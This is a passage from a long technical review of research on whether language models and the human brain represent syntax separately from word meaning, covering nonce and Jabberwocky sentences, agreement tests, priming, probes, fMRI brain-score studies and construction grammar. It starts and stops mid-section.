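| Nothing | The window fails | Slightly below that on sensible sentences |
| Another verb | The pepper falls and pulls | Slightly below that on sensible sentences |
| A prepositional phrase | The gift in the origins reflects | Close to chance |
| A relative clause | The passion that identifies the sellers binds | Close to chance |

BERT handled all nine structures fairly well when the sentences made sense, so its failures on nonsense suggest that it relied partly on familiar combinations of words. A further experiment supports this. Lasri and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training data, and replaced one word at a time. In sentences with an attractor, replacing the subject made little difference, but replacing the verb or a word close to it could lower accuracy considerably. Those nearby words belong to a different phrase and should not affect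 agreement.

BERT also did poorly on one structure without an attractor. In "The prisons insist the surprise happens", it may have treated "the surprise" as the object of "insist", or as the start of a longer noun phrase. Inserting "that" after the first verb solved the problem, so BERT could use a function word to identify the structure when the sentence contained one.

However, the near-chance scores may not be reliable. Among nine randomly chosen examples of the nonce sentences, "flows" is marked as the correct verb for "bombings" in one, and another contains "the cage examine". Both come from structures with an attractor. If the program often made mistakes like the one with "flows", BERT's measured accuracy would be close to chance no matter how well it identified the subject.

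A comparison with people makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. For *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022) generated new nonce sentences from a filtered version of the same vocabulary and asked 270 people to choose between two versions of each, such as "The admissions sing" and "The admissions sings". People's accuracy varied fairly little between structures. If many answers had been marked wrongly, it would have varied more.

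People also made more errors on nonsense sentences in every structure except the simplest, and their accuracy was often lowest where BERT's was. Across the nine structures, human and BERT accuracy correlated with an R² of 0.61 on sensible sentences and 0.65 on nonsense ones. But attractors in nonsense sentences reduced BERT's accuracy more than people's. People had more trouble than BERT with verbs inside relative clauses, like "need" in "The rhyme that the elders need happens", where the subject is right next to the verb but the sentence is hard to follow.

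Gulordava and colleagues' better results don't contradict these findings, because many of their sentences had no attractor. BERT is far smaller than today's models, so they may not share its failures.

### Rare words

Another way to limit the help from familiar words is to use words that a model has hardly seen. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tests small models, with around 150 million parameters, on such words. The models' training texts contained only 10 or 100 million words, so the researchers could count how often each word occurred in them.

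The test swaps words between two sentences. From "The strategist analyzes" and "The strategists analyze", for example, it makes "The strategists analyzes" and "The strategist analyze", and the model should give the original sentences higher probabilities. Similar swaps test meaning ("The boat is sleeping on the mat") and the form of a verb ("He couldn't sleeping last night"). The table shows how many points accuracy fell from the most frequent words to the rarest:

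| What the swap tests | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 32 | 29 |
| Form of the word | 20 | 18 |
| Agreement | 13 | 8 |

The rarest words in the tests of form and agreement included forms that never occurred in training. Performance on agreement fell the least, which makes sense if the models can use an ending without knowing the word. If the tokenizer splits "strategists" into a stem and "-s", the final piece is enough to identify the word as plural, much as a reader can tell that "drells" is plural.

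Algayres and colleagues conclude that word frequency isn't the main influence on how models acquire syntactic patterns. That fits the models trained on 100 million words, but in those trained on 10 million, agreement scores still rose fairly consistently with frequency. The test is also easier than Lasri's, because the words around the rare one still make sense, and the longer sentences usually separate subject and verb with a clause like "that can be trusted", which contains no competing noun. The results show that small models can apply agreement to unfamiliar words, but not that they can find the subject among several unfamiliar nouns.

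### Why improbable doesn't mean misunderstood

A more general measure of how a model reacts to nonsense is perplexity, which is high when the words of a text are hard to predict. For an autoregressive model and a text of *n* tokens, it is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}))

where the sum runs over all tokens x_i. For a masked model, researchers hide each token in turn and use its probability given the tokens on both sides.

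Arps and colleagues divided the perplexity of each SPUD sentence by that of its original. The ratio was above 1 for at least three quarters of the sentences in every language and model they tested, so the replacements did make the text harder to predict. Individual ratios varied enormously:

| Original | SPUD version | Ratio, mGPT | Ratio, mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Senate Committee on Appropriations | Can Bay Committee on Williss' | 1,028 | 35,735 |
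| THEY ARE VERY RUDE AND NASTY. | They Are allegedly happy And hidden. | 797 | 80 |
| Your cat will adjust quickly. | Your health will starve inappropriateliest. | 0.48 | 0.76 |

The large ratios come partly from originals that are well-known names or phrases. The sentence about the cat became easier to predict after the replacement. One likely reason is that "inappropriateliest" splits into several tokens, and the later ones are easy to guess from the rest of the word. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so easy tokens lower it. When Arps and colleagues hid each token together with the tokens after it in the same word, mBERT's ratio rose from 0.76 to 2.27.

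In all five languages, nonsense raised perplexity more for the autoregressive mGPT than for the masked mBERT, which matches the probe results. But among English-only models, nonsense affected the masked RoBERTa more than the autoregressive GPT-2. Arps and colleagues therefore suggest that the difference may come from training data and tokens rather than the type of model.

Even a huge ratio doesn't show that a model missed the structure. If each word belongs to one class, the probability of a word *w* of class *c* is

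p(w | context) = p(c | context) × p(w | c, context)

The model may predict the right class with confidence and still find the particular word absurd. With invented numbers for the gardener sentence and its nonce version:

| Context and next word | Probability of a past-tense verb | Probability of this verb, given that it is one | Probability of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old gardener **watered** | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
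| The square rumour **boiled** | 0.4 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 |

"Boiled" is a thousand times less probable than "watered", but the model gives a verb the same probability in both sentences. Perplexity combines the probability of a verb with the probability of the particular verb used, so it can't show which of them changed.

The agreement test largely avoids this problem because it compares two forms of the same verb, whose meanings fit the context about equally badly. In Gulordava and colleagues' nonce sentences, neither form was ever the network's most probable next word, but the network still usually gave the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

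### Priming

Priming can test a whole construction, whereas agreement tests only one link in a sentence. People who have just read "The boy threw the ball to the dog" are more likely to expect "The lawyer sent the letter to the client" than "The lawyer sent the client the letter". The content words are different, so the structure must carry over, though the repeated "to" may contribute.

Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, adapted this to 75 recurrent networks. They continued training each network on 20 sentences with one structure, then measured how much the surprisal of 50 other sentences fell. The two sets shared no content words apart from some modifiers. There were seven structures, including these:

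| Structure | Example |
|---|---|
| Object relative clause | The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the beautiful country |
| The same, without "that" | The conspiracy the employee welcomed divided the beautiful country |
| Passive relative clause | The conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee divided the beautiful country |
| Two verbs joined by "and" | The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the beautiful country |

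Surprisal fell most for sentences with the same structure as the training sentences, after correcting for their initial surprisal. Training on one kind of relative clause also lowered surprisal more for other kinds of relative clause than for sentences with "and". Plausibility seemed to matter less than structure. Training on odd sentences such as "The conspiracy welcomed the employee and…" helped the networks predict sensible sentences with "and" more than it helped them predict relative clauses.

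But sentences with the same structure usually share function words too, and a network could just learn to predict "that" or "and". Prasad and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on networks with no previous training, which had only the 20 sentences to learn from. The trained networks separated specific kinds of relative clause from other sentences better than the untrained ones, so they must have learned something beyond the shared words. For relative clauses as a whole, which have no function word in common, the trained networks did no better. The untrained networks could also distinguish sentences with relative clauses from those without, presumably because every sentence without one contained "and".

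More training text also made the networks separate structures less clearly, at least between 2 and 20 million words. We can infer little from this about models trained on trillions of words, but researchers have since found priming in much larger models. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, analysed replies by 16 Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, in 707 everyday conversations. An automatic parser divided each turn into grammar rules, such as "a noun phrase consists of a determiner and a noun". For a rule of average frequency, the odds that a model used it were about two to four times higher if the rule had occurred in the previous human turn than if it came from an unrelated conversation.

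The effect was larger for rare rules, as it is in people. However, a reply usually shares a topic with the turn before it, and all 16 models stayed closer to the previous turn in words and meaning than the human replies did. Eberstadt acknowledges that topic and vocabulary could explain some of the overlap. The older experiment is more informative here, despite its tiny networks. Researchers could combine the advantages of both experiments by using a matched group: they would replace the previous turn with nonce versions and check whether a large model still reused the original turn's rules.

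### Answering from the template

Models may also use structure where it shouldn't matter. Shaib and colleagues trained three sizes of OLMo 2, a family of open models, to complete about 21,600 factual statements in which each kind of fact always had the same template. Statements about countries, for example, took the form "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They then changed the wording, or used the template of an unrelated kind of fact, such as a work's genre. For the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, the share of correct answers was:

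| Wording | Usual template (%) | Template of another kind of fact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 93 | 56 |
| Random words of the same classes | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84 | 50 |

The model could give the fact in the usual template but often failed to in a different one. Replacing words in the usual template with their opposites made almost no difference. Shaib and colleagues infer that syntax can override meaning.

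The training data explain much of this. All templates were deliberately neutral, expressing only that two things were related. A film is related to both its director and its genre, so the template was the best indication of which answer to give. Training therefore rewarded models for relying on the template, which the test penalised.

It is also doubtful that the model was responding to syntax. Prompts made of random words kept the sequence of word classes, as nonce sentences do, but accuracy on them fell to 13%, lower than with the wrong template. Substituting antonyms leaves much of the wording intact. Shaib and colleagues' example, "Where is Paris undefined?", changes only one word of the question. They report that a model answered "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but the table shows that this was not typical. Most of the effect seems to come from familiar wording, and word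 classes alone had little effect.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models they hadn't trained on special data, including GPT-4o, on tasks such as judging whether a tweet is positive or negative. With synonyms in the instructions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 69% on templates they classed as familiar and 36% on the others. But they classed a template as familiar for a given example if the model had answered that example correctly with the original wording. A model that fails with one wording will often fail with a synonymous one too, so a gap was likely whether or not familiarity with the template mattered. They call the GPT-4o results speculative because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its training data included these templates. They didn't test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

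### Do probe scores predict behaviour?

If probes measured the grammar that models use, models with higher probe scores should make fewer grammatical mistakes. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) tested this with three kinds of syntax probe on 32 open-weight models. It compared the probes' attachment scores, UUAS and UAS, with the models' accuracy on BLiMP, a set of pairs of slightly different English sentences in which only one sentence per pair is grammatical. The probe scores did not clearly predict accuracy on BLiMP as a whole, on individual grammatical phenomena or on selected sets of difficult pairs. Similarly, Prasad and colleagues found in 2019 that networks that treated different relative clauses as more alike were no better at agreement across them.

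One reason may be that an attachment score counts every link equally, while a grammatical choice often depends on just one. "The mouse by the cat moves" has five links. A probe that attaches "moves" to "cat" instead of "mouse" still gets four right and scores 80%, but it misses the only link that decides between "moves" and "move". Unlabelled trees also leave out much of what BLiMP tests, including whether a noun is singular or plural.

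*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* concludes that targeted tests of behaviour remain the gold standard. The mouse sentence suggests why a probe can't replace them. Diego-Simón and colleagues' polar probe got most sentences of this kind wrong, yet BERT usually chose the correct verb in Lasri's sensible sentences with the same structure. The model may therefore have information that the probe misses, although the two experiments used different sentences and different sizes of BERT. Running both tests on the same nonce sentences would show whether a model chooses the wrong verb when the probe finds the wrong subject.

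## What has the method shown about language in the brain?

Neuroscientists also want to know whether grammar can be separated from word meaning in the brain. At first, they had people read specially written sentences in a scanner. More recently, some have used averaged vectors from a language model to represent the grammar of ordinary text.

### Jabberwocky sentences in the scanner

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, which follows the activity of nearby neurons with a delay of several seconds. It divides the brain into small cubes called voxels.

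In *Cortical representation of the constituent structure of sentences*, Pallier, Devauchelle and Dehaene (2011) used the method to look for brain regions that combine words into phrases. They showed people sequences of 12 French words, which ranged from lists of unconnected words to complete sentences. The sequences in between were made up of phrases of two, three, four or six words. A region that builds phrases should respond more strongly when the phrases are longer. Twenty people read real words, and another 20 read Jabberwocky versions.

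Longer phrases of real words increased activity in six regions on the left side of the brain. In three of these regions, two in or near Broca's area and one towards the back of the temporal lobe, activity increased about as much when the words were invented. In the other three, it increased only with real words. Pallier and colleagues concluded that the first three regions can represent syntax without help from word meaning.

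Fedorenko, Blank and colleagues disagreed in *Lack of selectivity for syntax relative to word meanings* (2020). In three experiments with real words, people read sentences with errors of grammar or meaning, read pairs of sentences that differed only in their words or only in their structure, and judged whether such pairs meant the same thing. No region responded more strongly to syntax than to word meaning, and some responded more strongly to word meaning. This is evidence against a region devoted to syntax, but the comparison depends on how large the two kinds of change are, and replacing the content words may be a bigger change than rearranging them.

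*Distributed Sensitivity to Syntax and Semantics throughout the Language Network* (Shain, Kean and colleagues, 2024) repeated the 2011 experiment in English with 40 people. Each person read both real and invented words, whereas Pallier and colleagues had tested the two on different people. The 2024 study also used a separate task to find each person's language regions, whose exact position varies from person to person. Pallier and colleagues had used group averages and chosen the regions from the same data that they then measured.

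Shain and colleagues confirmed that activity increases with phrase length, even for invented words, but they found this in every language region except one near the back of the parietal lobe. Every region responded more to real words, and in all but the posterior temporal region, length also had a larger effect with real words. That region could still be building structure in the same way for both kinds of text, even though it responds more to real words.

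In a further experiment, Shain and colleagues used stretches of ordinary text that mostly weren't complete phrases, and brain activity still increased with length. The length effect may therefore depend on how many consecutive words fit together, rather than on whether they complete a phrase.

### Predicting brain activity from syntactic vectors

Stories are more natural than lists of invented words, but many features of a story vary together. Caucheteux and colleagues point out, for example, that stressful passages may have simpler sentences and that people may read them faster. Researchers already knew that GPT-2's representations could predict brain activity during a story. But these representations mix grammar, meaning and word position, so a good prediction doesn't show which of them it depends on.

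Caucheteux and colleagues therefore compared GPT-2's ordinary vectors with the averages from ten matched sentences. They used fMRI recordings of 345 people who had listened to the 27 original stories. Their analysis had four steps:

1. They took a vector for every word from GPT-2's ninth layer, either for the original story or averaged over the matched sentences.
2. They added up the vectors of the words heard between one scan and the next. To allow for the delay in blood flow, they joined the sums from five successive intervals into one long vector x_i for each scan *i*.
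3. They averaged the recordings of everyone who had heard the same story. For each voxel, they then looked for the weights *w* that minimise Σ (y_i − w · x_i)² + λ‖w‖², where y_i is the measured activity and λ penalises large weights.
4. They used these weights to predict activity in about 2.5 minutes of recordings left out of the fitting, and computed the correlation between prediction and measurement. They repeated this for 100 different segments.

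The average correlation is the brain score. I write R(X₉) for the score of the ninth layer's ordinary vectors and R(S₉) for that of its syntactic vectors. R(X₀) and R(S₀) are the corresponding scores for the input layer, which contains no information from context. Subtracting one score from another gives four components:

| | From individual words | Added by context |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | R(S₀) | R(S₉) − R(S₀) |
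| Semantics | R(X₀) − R(S₀) | [R(X₉) − R(S₉)] − [R(X₀) − R(S₀)] |

The four components add up to R(X₉). Caucheteux and colleagues first subtracted the score for simple features of the speech, such as the number of words and speech sounds per scan.

None of the four components was limited to a single region. Syntax from context helped predict activity in the temporal and frontal lobes on both sides of the brain, and semantics from context also helped predict activity across widespread regions. Caucheteux and colleagues concluded that syntax and semantics share a distributed network instead of occupying separate modules.

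They also checked that sentence length or the words alone couldn't explain the results. Vectors for random words, for random Wikipedia sentences of matching length, and for the original sentences with their words shuffled all predicted brain activity less well. The results held for every layer of GPT-2, and five other models gave similar but lower scores.

The length control apparently used one random sentence for each original, while the syntactic vectors were averages over ten sentences. This is a weakness, because averaging removes much of the noise from individual words and could raise the score by itself. Averaging over ten random sentences of the same length would have been a fairer comparison.

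The syntactic vectors may also have predicted brain activity for a simpler reason. They preserve word class, so they distinguish content words from function words. If a brain region responds more when a speaker says more content words per second, a syntactic vector could predict this response without representing how the words fit together.

### What does the remainder contain?

Caucheteux and colleagues define semantics as whatever remains of a representation after removing syntax. They call this definition "very coarse", since it counts style and emotional tone as semantics even though neither is clearly a kind of meaning. It also counts some syntax as semantics, because averaging over matched sentences loses which noun has which role and leaves that information in the remainder. Ten sentences also give a noisy average, so R(S₉) is probably too low, which makes the remainder larger.

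The method can also err in the other direction, by overestimating the role of syntax. The regression with syntactic vectors comes first, so the method attributes to syntax any brain response that both syntax and meaning could predict. If stressful passages have simpler sentences, for example, a syntactic vector can predict a brain response to stress, and the subtraction then counts that response as syntactic.

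Subtracting correlations also makes the remainder look too small. Suppose the syntactic vectors score 0.3 and the full vectors 0.4, so subtraction gives semantics 0.1. Each set of vectors explains a share of the variance equal to its score squared, or 0.09 and 0.16. If syntax and semantics are independent, semantics explains the other 0.07 and would score √0.07, or about 0.26, by itself. That is close to the 0.3 for syntax, although subtraction makes semantics look three times weaker.

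A positive remainder shows that GPT-2's vectors for the actual words predict something that the averages miss, but that something may not be meaning. Overlapping maps of "syntax" and "semantics" are weak evidence that the same tissue handles both, because the measure of each includes some of the other.

Averaging over listeners also makes overlap more likely, because neighbouring specialised areas blur together if their positions differ slightly from person to person. The experiment by Shain and colleagues is better evidence for a shared network, because they located the regions separately in each person. But a voxel contains a great many neurons, so neither study can rule out separate groups of neurons within the same voxel.

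One way to avoid subtraction is to train separate models on different information. *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions’ Sensitivity to Semantics, Syntax* took this approach, training some models on syntactic features of text and others on semantic features. Both kinds of model predicted activity across a wide network of brain regions, but which kind predicted better, and by how much, varied between regions. This supports the view that the processing of syntax and semantics is distributed across the brain, though some regions may be more sensitive to one than the other.

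### How much do syntactic vectors add?

Feghhi and colleagues reversed the order of the analysis, starting with the simplest features that might predict brain activity and then adding syntactic vectors. They mainly used fMRI recordings from people reading short passages, one sentence at a time. One experiment had 384 sentences and nine participants, and the other had 243 sentences and six participants.

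Feghhi and colleagues first found a serious problem with how earlier studies had tested predictions on these recordings. Those studies had divided the sentences randomly into training and test sets, so sentences from the same passage often appeared in both. Scans taken close together are similar for reasons unrelated to language. A model given only information about which scans came from the same passage, and how close in time they were, made better predictions than GPT2-XL. Feghhi and colleagues therefore kept each passage entirely in either the training or the test set. Caucheteux and colleagues had held out continuous segments of their stories, which avoids most of this problem.

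With whole passages held out, Feghhi and colleagues measured how much of GPT2-XL's predictive power other features could account for:

| Features, added one after another | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Word vectors that ignore context | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Vectors for each word's particular sense | 86.2% | 92.5% |
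| Syntactic vectors, averaged over 100 matched sentences | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The syntactic vectors added only about four to five percentage points. These are shares of the variance in brain activity that GPT2-XL explained, which was itself just 3 to 4% of the total. For an untrained GPT2-XL, sentence length and position accounted for practically all of the predictive power, so a model can get a positive brain score without knowing any language.

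The small contribution of syntax depends partly on the order of the analysis. Longer sentences usually have more complex structures, and this analysis attributes whatever length and structure both predict to length. The analysis of the stories attributed whatever syntax shared with meaning to syntax. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to. A fairer summary would report three amounts: what only the syntactic vectors explain, what only the other features explain, and what either could explain.

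The recordings also differ. The reading experiments had only one scan per sentence, and Feghhi and colleagues summed the vectors of all the words in each sentence. This is a poor way to detect how the brain relates words to each other. They acknowledge that syntax and other complex features might contribute more in datasets with many more recordings per person.

### Changing the sentences that the model receives

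Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, used the same reading data but altered the sentences that GPT2-XL received. They fitted a regression on the original sentences, then tested how well the vectors for altered sentences predicted the brain's response to the originals. The scores are correlations:

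| Input to GPT2-XL | Brain score |
|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.35 |
| Words in reverse order | 0.27 |
| Content words only | 0.28 |
| Nouns and pronouns only | 0.21 |
| Function words only | 0.06 |
| Paraphrase | 0.31 |
| Another sentence from the same passage | 0.31 |
| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 |
| Random sentence | 0.01 |
| Random words | 0.03 |

Reversing the words lowered the score by about a quarter, while removing the content words lowered it by more than 80%. Kauf and colleagues concluded that word meaning contributes more than syntax to the similarity between the model and the brain. The pattern was much the same when they also fitted the regression on altered sentences, so unfamiliar input can't be the main reason for the lower scores. Most of the probing studies that used nonsense sentences lacked this check.

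However, none of these conditions keeps the structure of a sentence and replaces its content words. A syntax twin does both, so it would have been a more direct test. Removing the content words from one sentence left "in every to that", which has hardly any structure, and a random sentence usually differs from the original in both structure and meaning.

Kauf and colleagues also divided the sentences randomly, a practice Feghhi and colleagues criticise. Content words are a much better clue than function words to which passage a sentence comes from, so some of the advantage of content words may come from the similarity of scans taken close together. Part of the advantage is probably real, because word vectors also contributed a lot when Feghhi and colleagues held out whole passages.

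The brain may be sensitive to word order even if reversing the words lowers the brain score only slightly. The participants read the sentences in their normal order, and only the model received them in reverse. The brain score measures what the model and the brain have in common, so it misses any information about order that only the brain represents. *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, an fMRI study whose title states its main finding, provides some evidence for such a gap. It also found that long sentences evoke very similar brain activity whatever they mean, which is another reason to control for length.

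*Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* gives structure a larger role. It tested how people interpret scrambled sentences by presenting the words one at a time and letting people rearrange them. If readers can repair the order as they go, syntax can still be important even when the brain responds strongly to a scrambled sentence.

### Recent work

Since 2024, researchers seem to have applied the averaging method only to models, as Acevedo and colleagues did in 2026. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) compared models with recordings from electrodes inside the brain, but it relied on the rhythm of the sentences instead of averaging. If sentences of equal length follow each other at a steady pace, a response to whole sentences repeats at one frequency and a response to phrases at a higher one. Some electrodes recorded responses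 at the sentence frequency, some at the phrase frequency, some at both and some at neither. But the end of a sentence usually completes a thought as well as a grammatical structure, so a response at the sentence frequency could reflect either.

A better test of the averaging method may need little new material. Saha and colleagues had structural matches and paraphrases written for 627 sentences from the reading experiments, so brain recordings for those sentences already exist. Researchers could average a model's vectors over the structural matches and, separately, over the paraphrases, then compare how well the two averages predict brain activity in passages left out of the fitting. Semantics would then have its own vector instead of being defined as what remains after syntax is removed.

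## Does replacing the content words leave only structure?

Every use of matched sentences relies on the argument that if the content words vary and the structure doesn't, whatever stays constant in the model's vectors is structure. Acevedo and colleagues, for instance, expect differences in meaning to average out, at least approximately, and syntactic information to remain. But this argument also assumes that the sentences share nothing except their structure, which is never quite true.

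### What else the sentences have in common

"The old gardener watered the green tree" and "The young lawyer read the long letter" share several things besides a syntax tree:

| Shared feature | In these two sentences |
|---|---|
| Function words | "the", twice |
| Length | Seven words |
| Word positions | The verb comes fourth |
| Inflection | Past tense, singular nouns |
| Capitals and punctuation | One capital, no comma |
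| Register | Plain narration, as in a children's story |

Generation methods often preserve most of these on purpose. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with words that have the same detailed grammatical tag, and keeps function words, numbers, punctuation and capitals. It calls the result Jabberwocky text, but the replacements are real words from the same batch of text, so these are nonce sentences in the sense used here. The batch keeps its overall vocabulary.

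Some of these features belong to grammar, but a model could record all of them without representing which word depends on which. Suppose a model's sentence vector contained only four counts, shown here for sentences from two of Acevedo and colleagues' templates:

| Template | Sentence | Words | "the" | Prepositions | Plural nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | We must carefully observe the rules | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
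| A | You could neatly arrange the items | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | They were constantly monitored within the system | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | He was kindly remembered throughout the town | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The centroids are (6, 1, 0, 1) and (7, 1, 1, 0). A new sentence from template A, "She will kindly assist the newcomers", lies exactly on A's centroid and about 1.7 units from B's. Removing its projection on A's centroid leaves the zero vector, so the ablation would look like a complete success. But "Newcomers the assist kindly will she" has the same four counts. Although the centroids separate the templates perfectly, a sentence and its reversal always have the same vector.

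Features like these could also produce a high neighbour-based similarity between syntax twins. Suppose a model grouped sentences by one feature that twins always share, such as length, and arranged them randomly within each group. If a share p of the sentences has a given value of the feature, the twin of a sentence's nearest neighbour has an average rank of pN/2 among the *N* twins. Averaged over all sentences, the similarity is

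1 − Σ p²

where the sum runs over the values of the feature. Acevedo and colleagues' sentences have six to ten words. If the five lengths were equally common, length alone would give a similarity of 0.80. A feature with four equally common values, such as the class of the last word, would give 0.75. The similarity in DeepSeek-V3, with concatenated tokens, was above 0.7.

This means that a similarity of 0.7 requires nothing as complex as a syntax tree. It doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 groups sentences by length, and Song and Zhong's results suggest that position matters less in newer models than it did in GPT-2. The accuracy of 0.85 in recognising templates is harder to explain by length. With 96 templates of equal size and five lengths, a classifier using only length would be right about 5% of the time (5/96). The classifier must have used much more information than that, but the extra information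 could have come from word classes and function words.

Register is harder to see than length, but it follows from how people use sentence patterns. Shaib and colleagues call a template spuriously predictive of a subject area if it is significantly more frequent there than in the data as a whole. By Bayes' rule,

P(area | template) / P(area) = P(template | area) / P(template)

If a template makes up 3% of the sentences in recipes and 1% of all sentences, a sentence that follows it is three times as likely as an average sentence to come from a recipe. This helps a model predict words, so its vectors may well encode something like "recipe" even after all the content words have been replaced. Averaging the vectors of sentences that share the template can't remove this information, because they all contain it.

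### Designs that separate structure from the rest

Length is the easiest feature to control. Researchers can limit comparisons to templates with the same number of words and, because models process tokens, the same number of tokens.

Function words can vary within a group, as in "This old gardener watered every green tree" and "A young lawyer read the long letter". But the choice can't be entirely random, because "many" needs a plural noun and "of" rarely fits where "during" does. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) uses a modified English that replaces function words with randomly assigned invented words, and acknowledges that this disrupts the natural links between function words and content words.

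The most direct control is to keep the word classes the same and change the tree:

- She washed the shirt with a sponge.
- She washed the shirt with a collar.

"With a sponge" describes the washing, and "with a collar" describes the shirt. The sentences have the same length, function words and order of word classes, so none of these could cause a difference between the centroids of two such groups. Acevedo and colleagues' dataset doesn't contain this comparison, because each of their templates stands for a single structure. However, the two groups would also differ in meaning. The last noun is a tool throughout the first group and part of an object throughout the second, so the centroids might only reflect the difference between tools and parts.

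Another design uses the same words in both groups. "The cat that chased the dog slept" and "The cat that the dog chased slept" contain the same seven words, so counting words cannot distinguish them. But their word classes come in a different order, and a model could detect that without building a syntax tree.

An ambiguous sentence avoids both problems. "She saw the man with the telescope" can follow a sentence in which she has the telescope or one in which the man has it. The words and their order are identical in both cases, and only the earlier context determines the syntax tree. The two contexts would have to use the same vocabulary, and the test would need many different sentences to average out what is specific to telescopes. Even then, the two groups of sentences would differ in who has the object as well as in structure, because the structure of these sentences determines their meaning.

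It would also help to run the same analysis on lists of invented words of different lengths. These have neither known words nor sentence structure, so they would give a baseline for the averaging method. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary sentences, lists of real words, Jabberwocky sentences and lists of invented words. It measures how closely different models match in which inputs they represent as similar. The match was closest for ordinary sentences but still substantial for lists of invented words. The paper compares models, not templates, so its results aren't direct evidence about centroids, but they show that vectors can be arranged systematically for reasons unrelated to grammar or word meaning.

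### Structure limits the choice of words

Controlling for everything in the table would still leave a problem with the content words. In "The mayor said that the bridge was unsafe", "said" could be replaced with "thought", "believed", "claimed", "knew" or "hoped", but nearly all the verbs that fit before a "that" clause are verbs of saying or thinking. Researchers who replace the verb and keep the grammar the same will therefore also keep part of the verb's meaning.

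Averaging over more sentences doesn't remove the meaning shared by the verbs that fit a structure. Suppose one number in a verb's vector is 1 for verbs of saying and thinking and 0 for all others, and that one past-tense verb in ten is of this kind. If any past-tense verb can replace "said", this number averages 0.1, but the group contains ungrammatical sentences like "The mayor ate that the bridge was unsafe". If only verbs that take a "that" clause can replace it, the average is close to 1, however many sentences the group contains.

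The link between meaning and valency is regular enough for dictionaries to use. WordNet, an electronic dictionary that programs often use, groups words into sets of synonyms. *A neuro-symbolic approach to translate English to logic and ontology* describes one set, containing "give", "hand", "pass" and "reach", for which WordNet lists the same three sentence frames for every verb. A program looking for a verb to replace "give" in "She gave him the letter" will often find another verb of giving.

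Strict matching also reduces the variety of words. In the nonce treebanks of Arps and colleagues, the ratio of distinct tokens to total tokens was 19% lower than in the original text for English and 33% lower for French.

The new words also provide clues to their grammatical roles, because each had already occurred in the same kind of position. Even with mBERT's context-free input vectors, Arps and colleagues' probe gave 65.4% of English words the right relation label, such as subject or object, and its accuracy fell by only 1.6 points on the nonce sentences. They attribute the small drop to the fact that replacement disturbs which words occur together but preserves, for example, a word's tendency to be a subject. A probe can therefore do fairly well on strictly matched nonsense sentences without using sentence structure.

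Looser matching removes more of this information, but it makes sentences ungrammatical, as the blind ratings showed. Invented words don't solve the problem, because the sentence gives them a meaning even though they have no established valency or usage. A reader of "The mayor blicked that the bridge was unsafe" will assume that blicking is a way of saying or thinking.

One partial solution is to use only verbs that occur in both of the patterns being compared. "Remember", "forget" and "mention" can take either a noun phrase or a "that" clause, so the groups could contain the same verbs. Subtracting one centroid from the other would then cancel any meaning that a verb has in both patterns, but not a change in meaning that the pattern itself causes. For example, knowing someone means being acquainted with them, while knowing that something happened means having a piece of information.

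### Do sentence patterns have meanings?

Construction grammar, a family of theories associated with the linguist Adele Goldberg, holds that sentence patterns carry meaning themselves. According to *The FCG Editor*, it treats all linguistic knowledge as constructions, which pair a form with a meaning, and draws no sharp line between words and grammar rules. "Break a leg!" is one construction, and an abstract pattern such as subject, verb, object and second object is another.

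The rival view is that the verb determines its arguments. "Hit" needs an object and "sneeze" can't take one, and a speaker learns this along with the word. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Neural reality of argument structure constructions*, discuss a sentence that is hard for this view to explain, "He sneezed the napkin off the table". Either "sneeze" has a second, rather implausible sense, to move something by sneezing, or the meaning of movement comes from the sentence pattern. Goldberg argued that it comes from the pattern. *Understanding Is a Process* gives a similar example, "She blinked the snow off of her eyelashes", and notes that many linguistic theories treat such uses as peripheral.

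If Goldberg is right, a matched group can't be free of meaning. Every sentence like "She gave him the letter" would share the idea that somebody transfers something to somebody, whatever its verb. The template's centroid would rightly include that idea.

Psychologists have tested this with verbs that people have never seen. *The facilitation of constructional meaning in the processing of Mandarin innovative Bei* reviews a study in which people read sentences that used the noun "crutch" as a verb. When asked which sentence fitted a statement about a transfer, they tended to choose the two-object sentence, such as "Tom crutched Lyn an apple", over "Tom crutched an apple".

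Johnson and Goldberg (2013) used wholly invented content words. People read a sentence such as "He daxed her the norp" and then decided as quickly as possible whether a string of letters was an English word. They recognised a verb faster if its meaning matched the pattern, as "gave" does here, than if it didn't, as with "made". The effect also appeared with the rarer "handed" and, most weakly, with "transferred". The result for "transferred" matters most because the verb has the right meaning but doesn't normally occur in this pattern. If readers had only learned which verbs occur in the pattern, there would be little reason to expect them to recognise "transferred" faster.

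### The test on language models

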